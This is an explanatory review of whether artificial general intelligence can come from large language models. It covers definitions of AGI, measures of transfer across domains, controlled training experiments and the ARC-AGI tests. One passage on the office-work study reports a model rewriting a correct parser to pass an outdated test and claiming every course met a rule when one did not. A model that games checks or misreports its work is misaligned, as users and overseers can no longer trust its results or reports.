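# Artificial general intelligence without large language models, and the transfer of learning across unrelated domains

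## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The most capable general-purpose AI systems today rest on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Some researchers think LLMs will not lead to AGI. They hold that an LLM cannot apply what it learns in one domain to an unrelated one, or pick up a new skill unaided. They expect AGI to come from a different kind of system, perhaps in about twenty years.

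Several well-known figures hold parts of this view. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has started a company to build systems that learn how the world works by observing it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), wants machines that learn from their own experience. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine neural networks with something else. Other people think AGI is close or already here. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced in 2023 that AGI was here. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "AGI", "architecture" and "transfer" in different senses.

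### How an LLM is made and used

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. An LLM receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Nearly every current LLM is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. Attention sets the transformer apart from earlier networks. For each token, the network computes how relevant the other tokens in view are and mixes in information from them accordingly. According to ACM Queue, a computing magazine, adding attention lets the network learn context by tracking relationships in a sequence. After many layers of this, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

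Pretraining sets the weights. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. To predict the last line of a worked chemistry problem, for example, it helps to be able to do the chemistry. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, therefore argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities.

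In post-training, which comes next, people and increasingly other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the answers with good ratings. The developer then applies reinforcement learning (RL), setting tasks such as programming problems and strengthening whatever led to success. After that the weights normally stay fixed. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer, describes this sequence and the critics' complaint that the model learns from the products of human learning and has no experience of its own. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* counts LLMs' fixed store of knowledge among the main gaps between them and people.

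A model can improve at a task even when its weights are fixed. If a user puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the input, the model often does the next case better. This is called in-context learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) recounts that researchers had demonstrated it by 2020 in a model with 175 billion weights. The improvement lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input.

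Commercial products add software around the network that can let the model search the web, run code, or write notes to a file and read them back next week. An LLM system is the network together with its tools, notes and controlling software. Such a system can retain information from last week even though no weight has changed, which is one reason the claim "LLMs can't learn after training" is harder to assess than it sounds.

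It also matters whether a test measures the bare model or the whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because people do not use the bare model. They concede that the score then depends partly on the harness, the software through which the model takes the test, much as a calculator can make a person seem cleverer.

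### What "architecture" can mean

When a critic says that the LLM architecture is the problem, "architecture" can mean the network, the training objective, or the whole LLM system. These differ enough that a critic can reject one and accept another.

Some of the claims are about the network's architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, an earlier network for handling sequences. Marcus reads this as a concession to his side, but it is a smaller one than his headline suggests, since a developer could train the new architecture on next-token prediction and the result would still be a large language model. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), Pathway's chief executive says the company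 also wants to move beyond the transformer, towards models that learn from experience and reason in "latent space" (in internal numerical states instead of written-out words). Pathway has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

LeCun objects mainly to the training objective of LLMs. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary, leaving out the detail of individual words or pixels. It could still use transformers as building blocks. Sutton objects to where LLMs' learning comes from. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says he is aiming for agents that continuously learn from their own experience "rather than from us", and reports his estimate that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

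Rejecting the whole LLM system means making the much stronger claim that no combination of tools, stored notes, search and further training, built around a text-pretrained network, will ever make up for what the network lacks. The failure of a model without these additions is only weak evidence for that claim.

Hybrid systems need a classification rule, or every success will be credited to both sides. A hybrid is an LLM system if its general ability depends on a network pretrained to predict text, whatever other components it has. Otherwise it is non-LLM, even if it contains a transformer. By this rule, an LLM that passes its proofs to a logic checker is an LLM system, while a transformer trained only on video and robot movements is not. A practical check is to remove the text-pretrained part and see how much general ability remains.

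Some systems are hard to classify. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network, which is plainly non-LLM. They then combined it with a neural solver that had won the previous year's contest, and the pair did better than either alone. Whether the pair counts as non-LLM depends on whether the neural solver began as a pretrained language model and on how much it contributes. The usual label for such combinations, "neurosymbolic", does not specify either of these things.

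### Three definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed unit of measurement. Burnell and colleagues recount that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001. Most current uses of the term define AGI by one of three criteria: the breadth of tasks a system can do, how efficiently it learns new skills, or whether it can economically substitute for workers.

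*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten components from a standard psychological model of human abilities, weights each at 10%, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned the full ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system that stored no new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, including learning, and compare a system's performance with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They deliberately measure what a system accomplishes rather than how, so their definition does not assume a particular architecture.

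ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests and tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Its co-founder François Chollet had earlier developed this idea into a formal measure of intelligence. On this definition, having many skills is weak evidence of AGI, because a system can acquire any of them with enough training data. ARC Prize's test *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. The test compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. This comes close to autonomous skill acquisition, which means becoming competent at a new task by one's own exploration, without task-specific training arranged by people.

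OpenAI's 2018 charter supplies the economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not predict automation, and ARC Prize calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

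The choice of definition changes what a critic of LLMs has to show. Under the economic definition, an LLM system with no far transfer could still be AGI if its training covered most paid work, though it might not keep up as that work changed. The same system would not meet the learning-efficiency definition, however much work it did. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association, includes transfer in its definition, as competence that carries across arbitrary tasks and domains. Anyone who uses that definition and thinks LLMs lack transfer has ruled them out as AGI by definition, without learning what they will be able to do.

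Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared the verdicts under several families of definition on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a performance-based definition and failed under the skill-acquisition and psychological-profile ones. It remained undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight today. The verdict also depends on the definition in a later post, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which restricts AGI to intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer and judges a new model from the company Anthropic to be "almost" there. The post acknowledges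 that this restriction leaves out most actual jobs.

### Transfer, and what only looks like it

Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by having learned another. Call the earlier task A and the later one B. Two simple formulas measure it:

gain = (score on B after learning A) − (score on B without A)

saving = (examples of B needed without A) ÷ (examples of B needed with A)

Suppose a developer has two identical copies of a system and teaches one of them to analyse musical harmony (A). Both copies then study 200 examples of soil classification (B) and take the same test. The copy that learned harmony scores 61% and the other scores 52%, so the gain is 9 percentage points. The developer keeps training both copies until each reaches 70%. The copy that learned harmony needs 600 examples and the other needs 900, so the saving is 900 ÷ 600 = 1.5. If learning harmony had made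 soil classification harder to learn, the gain would have been negative and the saving below 1.

For a fair comparison, the developer must give both copies the same number of B examples when computing the gain, and the same target score when computing the saving. If both copies end up near 100%, the gain is close to zero even if one got there much faster. If the copy that learned A needs no examples of B, computing the saving would mean dividing by zero, so only the gain is usable.

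Music and soil share little content or format, so a positive result here would be far transfer. A gain from one programming language to another would be near transfer, and hardly anyone disputes that LLMs can do this. ARC Prize itself granted, when announcing its first contest, that LLMs apply memorised patterns in "adjacent contexts". The dispute is over how far from their training material LLMs can apply those patterns, and there is no accepted scale for the distance between two domains.

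Coverage is the main thing mistaken for transfer. Suppose the invented system's pretraining text had included soil surveys and textbooks. Both copies might then score 85% before seeing any of the developer's examples, and the gain from harmony would be about zero. Someone who saw only the 85%, from a system famous for its music, could easily conclude that it generalises widely, when in fact B was already in the training data.

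Average scores cannot distinguish the two. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. That is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a thousand separate specialist models behind one chat window could score well with no transfer among them. The formulas above require a version of the system that never learned A, which normally doesn't exist for a model pretrained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore either train matched models themselves or look for a B that cannot have been in the training data.

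The second approach requires a held-out test, whose material the developer has deliberately kept out of training. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason. Keeping the questions secret may not be enough, because a model that has never seen a question may have been trained on thousands like it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even carefully built static tests become vulnerable once training data expands to target them.

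Coverage is still useful. A patient whose disease is in the training data has no reason to care whether the diagnosis involved transfer. Critics object to the amount of data required. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI researchers whom Musser quotes, says a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should read far less than a person does and learn better from it.

### The four claims

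With the terms fixed, the view comes apart into four claims:

1. LLMs lack far transfer and autonomous skill acquisition.
2. The lack lies in the architecture, and nobody can repair it within that architecture.
3. Another architecture can supply both abilities.
4. That architecture will yield AGI in about twenty years.

ARC Prize's contest announcement made the first two claims bluntly. It said that LLMs cannot generate new reasoning for novel situations, that more scale will not enable them to learn new skills, and that the field needs new architectures or algorithms. Many people reject the premise that LLMs lack general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises an argument that current LLMs already count as generally intelligent, since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

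Critics often move from claim 1 to claim 2 without the separate argument that this step needs. A deficit in today's models could come from the network, the training, or something that developers have not yet added. LeCun's best-known sentence on the subject, that we will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", is weaker than claim 2 because it does not rule out an LLM with something added.

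Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2 either. Bakshi argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, because general intelligence has to satisfy computational, evolutionary, legal and economic constraints, and progress on one does not carry over to the rest. The paper is a single-author preprint and its analogies from law are debatable, but its conclusion would rule out LeCun's programme along with OpenAI's. LeCun and Marcus also disagree about how different the new architecture has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that LeCun expects the first AGIs to remain within deep learning, the broad family of many-layered neural networks that includes LLMs, whereas Marcus expects deep learning plus something from outside it. The two views require discoveries of different sizes, which affects any date attached to claim 4.

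Claim 3 could also be true while claims 1 and 2 are false. There may be several ways to build AGI, including LLMs, so a success for a world model (a learned model that predicts how a situation will change) is not in itself evidence against LLMs. Saying that AGI *will* come from another architecture adds a prediction about which approach will get there first. Transformer's survey of the companies betting against LLMs acknowledges that LLMs may reach AGI before any of the alternatives do.

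## Does training an LLM in one domain improve it in another?

Researchers can compare two copies of a real LLM by training one further on domain A and testing both in domain B. Both copies had the same pretraining, so what the model already knew about B cannot by itself produce a difference between them. Most of these experiments give neither copy any examples from B, so they measure transfer by how much better the further-trained copy performs in B than the other copy.

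The comparison can still mislead, because a model fresh from pretraining often fails a test by rambling or by not giving its answer in the format the grading program expects. Almost any further training fixes this, and the resulting rise in score can be mistaken for transfer.

### From office work to software

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and none involved software engineering. After each task, a program checked the resulting files and records against several criteria, and the model's reward was the fraction of them met.

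The researchers then tested both copies on SWE-Bench Pro, which measures how well a model fixes reported problems in real software projects. The original copy solved 20.5% of the tasks and the trained copy 26.3%, a net gain of 42 over the 731 tasks compared. The trained copy solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Gains were larger on tasks closer to the training material. Scores rose from 22.2% to 31.8% on an outside test of working with many tools, and from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 office tasks that the researchers had held back.

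Ritchie and colleagues argue that the model acquired four working habits from the office tasks, which could not have taught it facts about the software projects. The habits are choosing the right immediate target, gathering and keeping the information a task needs, keeping the larger requirement in mind during a local repair, and checking the result against the environment.

In their examples, the original copy made the same kind of mistake in both domains. One office task was to plan a set of courses, all at second-year level. The original copy correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester and stated that every course met the rule. In a software task, it wrote a correct text parser, then changed it to pass an outdated test that required different behaviour. The trained copy avoided both mistakes.

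Statistics from all 731 software tasks also support this. The share of runs in which the model used a standard testing program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines of code fell from 416 to 112. The evidence for the four habits themselves is weaker. The researchers used another LLM to find where each failed run had gone wrong, and settled on the four categories while reading the results. They examined only tasks that the trained copy had newly solved, leaving out the 35 or so that only the original model had solved.

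The first stage of the training raises a bigger doubt. The original model rarely passed an office task, so before RL the researchers had it imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 presumably learned some of its habits from software training, so part of the apparent transfer from office work could be software habits passed on by imitation. Testing the model on software between the imitation and RL stages would have helped to separate their effects. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they had one training run and no matched comparison with software training. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

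### Mathematics, and two ways of teaching it

Mathematics is a popular training domain because a program can mark the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics examples. For the fine-tuned copies, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. The RL copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was correct.

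The published scores are detailed enough to calculate the transfer. The first four tests below cover mathematics. The other four cover answering questions in a conversation (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up statements (HaluEval).

| Test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 42.7 | 328.5% |
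| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 308.6% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 27.4 | 45.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 5.9 | 21.1% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 18.2 | 182.0% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 9.3% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 5.0 | 14.0% |

The plain gain outside mathematics is the average of the last four differences:

(18.2 + 6.3 + 0.8 + 5.0) ÷ 4 = 7.6 points

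Huan and colleagues prefer a relative measure, the Transferability Index. It averages the last column for each group of tests and divides the result outside mathematics by the result in mathematics:

mathematics: (328.5 + 308.6 + 45.4 + 21.1) ÷ 4 = 175.9%

outside mathematics: (182.0 + 9.3 + 1.2 + 14.0) ÷ 4 = 51.6%

index: 51.6 ÷ 175.9 = 29.3%

Most of the 29% index comes from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that a modest gain counts as 182%. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 5% and the plain gain to 4.0 points.

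The same weakness affects the paper's second group of tests, which covers science, programming, medicine and planning. The RL copy's average there rose from 30.2% to 51.0% (the paper prints 60.0%, which does not match its own four scores). More than half of that increase comes from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Mathematical skill is an unlikely cause, because one of the fine-tuned copies hardly improved in mathematics, from an average of 27.7% to 32.3%, and still reached 69.3% on the planning test. The base model was probably failing to answer in the expected form, and any of the three kinds of training fixed this. The gains of 15.1 points in graduate-level science and 10.9 in programming are more convincing evidence of transfer.

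Fine-tuning had a very different effect outside mathematics. The copy fine-tuned on long worked solutions nearly matched the RL copy on the mathematics tests, averaging 49.8% against 53.8%. On the four tests in the lower half of the table, its average fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. RL strengthens or weakens outputs the model already produces, while fine-tuning pulls it towards another model's text. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL copy chose 14 words or word-pieces that the base model would have ranked differently. The fine-tuned copy chose 158, including many uses of "Hmm" and "Wait" carried over from mathematical reasoning.

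Much of RL's advantage therefore comes from doing less damage to a model's other abilities. On the instruction-following test, the RL copy kept its original score, while the fine-tuned copies lost more than 25 points. Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 models trained by other people and again found the RL models kept or improved their other abilities more often. That survey is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison because those models differed in many ways besides the training method.

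### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They used 16 tests to compare 18 publicly available RL models with the models they were trained from. Accuracy rose by 2.87% in the domains the RL had covered and fell by 3.19% in the others. One model, trained by RL on programming, gained 30.12% in that domain and lost 23.31% in the others.

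They then ran a controlled experiment, training three copies of a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other subjects that need background knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy questions helped somewhat with mathematics and code, but transferred poorly from one knowledge-heavy subject to another.

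Huan and colleagues found benefits well outside mathematics, but Hu and colleagues did not. The models differ in size, which may contribute, but the different starting points seem to me the more likely reason because answer format matters so much in this field.

Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded models that had only been pretrained, so the models they used could already follow instructions and give answers that a program could mark. Training therefore couldn't produce easy gains by teaching those skills, and performance in law and medicine improved little.

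In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between six domains. They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time and tested each copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting the output of code improved mainly with training in the same domain. Within mathematics and code, training from other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the hard ones. To limit the effect of answer format, the researchers kept training until scores levelled off and checked that the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start, showed the same pattern.

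Cheng and colleagues propose pretraining coverage as the explanation. They suggest that the base models' pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that RL in almost any domain made that material easier to use. In support, they found that when the 7-billion-weight base model had 64 tries at each problem in a mathematics contest, it solved as many as the RL-trained model did, so the ability was already there and RL made it more reliable. But on logic-grid puzzles, the RL-trained models stayed ahead however many tries the base models had. Cheng and colleagues inferred how much of each domain the pretraining data covered rather than measuring it.

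*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. A model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. Scores on a separate puzzle test barely changed unless the training included puzzles. The proposed explanation is again thin coverage in pretraining.

Even mathematics and code do not always help each other. In *Agentic Proposing*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a strong 30-billion-weight reasoning model on several existing datasets for comparison with their own. Training on the dataset named for mathematics lowered a programming score from 66.0% to 58.4%, and training on the one named for code lowered a mathematics score from 85.0% to 81.1%. The paper describes all its training sets as mixed, so these two may each include other subjects. The paper also claims cross-domain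 transfer, but that result is no better as a test, because the model that improved in science had trained on science and coding problems.

A seemingly negative result about law deserves less weight than any of these. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 items from psychological tests of rationality. They looked for a correlation between the two sets of scores and reported "limited transfer". But they did not train any models, so the study could not show whether training in one domain improves performance in another. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Even a strong correlation would not have shown transfer, because a larger model may be better at both.

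### Games and puzzles

Games are attractive for training because they supply endless practice and contain no school mathematics. The clearest positive result comes from *Play to Generalize* (2025), which used a model that takes images as well as text. RL on Snake raised the model's overall performance on tests outside the game by 12.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on Snake lowered it by 1.9%.

The differences between topics make it less likely that the model only learned to format its answers better, since that should have helped about equally across all topics. Training on Snake, which takes place on a two-dimensional grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions. Training on a second game, about rotating three-dimensional objects, helped with angles and lengths. But Snake and coordinate geometry both involve reading positions off a grid, so they are more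 similar than they may seem.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) tested logic puzzles instead. A base model trained on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, scored 68.4% on the mathematics test MATH500. The developer's own instruction-trained version of the model scored 69.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the puzzle-trained model solved six and the developer's version solved four. The answer-format problem is most serious here, because ordinary instruction training worked about as well as the puzzles, so the puzzles may not have been special. Their effect on programming was inconsistent, perhaps because the fixed format of the puzzle answers does not suit code.

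Two studies used Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games and planning problems, and raised scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by at least 6%. It did not improve performance on school mathematics or database queries. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) varied the amount of Sokoban training. Doubling it from 150 to 300 steps raised the gain in Sokoban from 36.0 to 67.9 points, but the WebShop score rose only from 15.0% to 15.8%, and the score on simulated household chores fell from 20.5% to 19.2%. If Sokoban skill itself carried over, the extra training should have helped more on these other tasks. The two studies' results would be consistent if a little game training teaches a model to act in turns and respond to what happens, which is useful in a simulated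 shop, while further training teaches it Sokoban.

Better controls exist. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models by having them play competitive games against themselves. Before each test, the untrained base model gets worked examples and the trained models get none. The examples show the base model how to answer, which removes much of its disadvantage. *GlyphBench* (2026) is set up to test copies trained on games, on mathematics and on code with identical problems from a separate collection, so that the benefit of games can be compared with that of ordinary training.

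### How far did anything travel?

The grouping by distance below is a judgement. Near pairs share most of their content or format, and far pairs share little of either.

| Distance | Trained on → tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Mathematics ↔ code | Gains in Hu and colleagues, losses in Jiao and colleagues |
| Near | Sokoban → other games and planning | Gains in *lmgame-Bench* |
| Middle | Office work → software | 5.8 points in Ritchie and colleagues |
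| Middle | Snake → visual mathematics | Gains, largest on coordinates and expressions, in *Play to Generalize* |
| Middle | Logic puzzles → mathematics | Gains in *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Middle | Mathematics or science → logic | Little, in Cheng and colleagues and *When Domains Interact* |
| Far | Mathematics → conversation, instructions, common sense | 7.6 points, or 4.0 without one test, in Huan and colleagues |
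| Far | Mathematics or code → law, finance, medicine | None in Hu and colleagues |
| Far | Knowledge-heavy subjects → mathematics and code | Some in Hu and colleagues |
| Far | Sokoban or Tetris → school mathematics, databases | None in *lmgame-Bench* |

Office work counts as middle distance from software engineering because the subjects differ but the tasks share a format. In both, the model works through dozens of steps, calling tools, reading files and keeping track of what it has found.

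Two of the far comparisons show a gain. The gain in Huan and colleagues falls to a few points when CoQA is excluded, and the base model's trouble with answer format could explain some of what remains. Format is a poor explanation for the gain in Hu and colleagues, because the starting model could already answer properly, but that model had been heavily pretrained on the target domains, mathematics and code. Once both shared format and pretraining coverage are taken into account, none of the ten training studies clearly shows far transfer.

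The untrained copy had read the same material, so coverage alone does not explain a gain, but the gain may come from making better use of existing knowledge. If office training leads a model to check its work more often, and so to make better use of what it knows about software, something real has transferred. A critic can fairly answer that this would not help in a domain the model knows nothing about. Outside training did little for logic puzzles, where coverage was probably thin.

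These experiments also have limits that favour neither side. All used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and several used only a few thousand training examples. None gave people the same training, so they cannot show that a person who practised Sokoban would have done better at school mathematics.

### Ready abstractions and checkable answers

Mathematics and code are repeatedly among the domains that benefit. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the abstractions that writing in these fields already contains, such as algebraic notation and programming languages. An abstraction keeps the essential features of a situation and drops the rest, in a form that people can combine with other abstractions. They argue that LLMs reason deeply only where people have already built such abstractions, because learning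 to predict text does not force a network to form its own.

Belova and colleagues call the shortage of abstractions "a possible cause" in a position paper that argues from other people's experiments. There are at least two rival explanations. Programs can check answers in mathematics and code, which makes RL easy to apply, and pretraining data contains plenty of both. Results from mathematics and code alone cannot separate the three explanations, because both fields have abstractions, checkable answers and plentiful pretraining data.

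Logic puzzles are more informative. They have clear rules and checkable answers, yet models did poorly before training on them, and afterwards one reached 97%. Evidently a model doesn't do well in a field just because the field has abstractions. Belova and colleagues could reply that the abstractions must appear in the training data, where logic puzzles are probably rare. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their explanation hard to distinguish from the simpler one that models do well on what their training data covers.

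Office work has no formal theory comparable to algebra, but Ritchie and colleagues wrote programs to check the finished work, and training raised the model's success on tasks held back from training from 4 in 40 to 11 in 40. This suggests that a field's answers can be made checkable even if the field has no formal theory. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether open-ended answers to science questions matched the reference answers.

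The results on law, finance and medicine fit the argument better. Hu and colleagues describe reasoning in those fields as lacking well-defined intermediate steps, and gains in one of them did not spread to the others, whereas gains did spread between mathematics and code. Shared abstractions may well help a skill spread, but they look less necessary for acquiring it, for which practice with checkable answers seems to matter more. Another possibility is that questions about law and medicine depend more on facts than on reasoning, in which case training in reasoning would help little even if the fields shared abstractions.

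Even if the argument is right, it gives limited support to the claim that the architecture of LLMs is at fault, because Belova and colleagues put much of the blame on the training data. They propose building explicit maps of the concepts and relations in a field, generating exercises from them, and training small language models on the exercises. Those specialist models would still be LLMs. A direct test would train two copies of a model on exercises in one field, such as medicine, with the same answers and the same marking. One set of exercises would be built from such a map and the other from ordinary textbooks. If the first copy then did better on unfamiliar medical problems, the improvement would be due to the abstractions.

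## How well do LLMs handle tasks and subjects they were not trained on?

Most of the transfer experiments were hard to interpret because the models' pretraining data may have already covered the tasks being tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing tasks that nobody has written about, or by training a model on text older than the subject of the test. They can also use unsolved problems in mathematics, because no training text contains their solutions.

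### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet set out the case for invented tasks in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In it he turned the idea behind ARC Prize's definition of AGI, efficiency in learning new skills, into a formula that takes account of what a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed after that. In simplified symbols:

intelligence = average over tasks of D ÷ (P + E)

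For each task, Chollet sets a target level of skill and considers the shortest computer program that reaches it. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's starting knowledge supplies. E, for experience, is the share the system picks up in training. D, the difficulty of generalising, is the share missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. If the test cases closely resemble the training examples, D is near zero and the system earns almost no credit for mastering the task.

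Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with D = 0.5, and both start with P = 0.1. The first needs experience E = 0.3 and the second needs E = 0.8. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.56, although an ordinary test of skill would rank them equal.

The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training. Nobody can compute it for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Its practical use is in designing tests. A tester can keep P low by relying only on knowledge that everyone has, E low by giving few examples, and D high by making every task different.

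The more priors and experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill, the lower it scores on Chollet's measure of intelligence. An LLM's pretraining counts as one or the other, so an LLM could be skilled at thousands of tasks and still score poorly.

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize hold that a model with only pretraining retrieves patterns from its training text and interpolates between them. In *ARC-AGI-3*, they say that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have some ability to handle new problems, but only in domains that pretraining covers well and where a program can check answers exactly. They say human reasoning does not depend on knowing the domain in this way. That contrast is too sharp, because psychologists have long known that people often do much better on a logical problem about a familiar social rule than on the same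 problem about letters and numbers.

### A puzzle and a game

The first two versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change that follows some rule. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. In an invented example, a grid contains grey shapes with one, two or three holes, and a strip along the top shows small coloured samples. In the example pairs, each grey shape takes the colour of the sample with the same number of holes, and any shape touching the border then disappears. People take about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for one from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle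 was solvable.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. ARC Prize tells an AI model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to experiment to learn what the coloured blocks do and what ends the level.

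The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep players from relying on prior knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers and everyday symbols (such as green for "go") and avoided resemblances to existing games. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

To score a completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a fairly good human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. Later levels carry more weight. Here is an invented game in which an AI completes four levels out of five:

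| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

game score = (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 4.81 ÷ 15 = 32.1%

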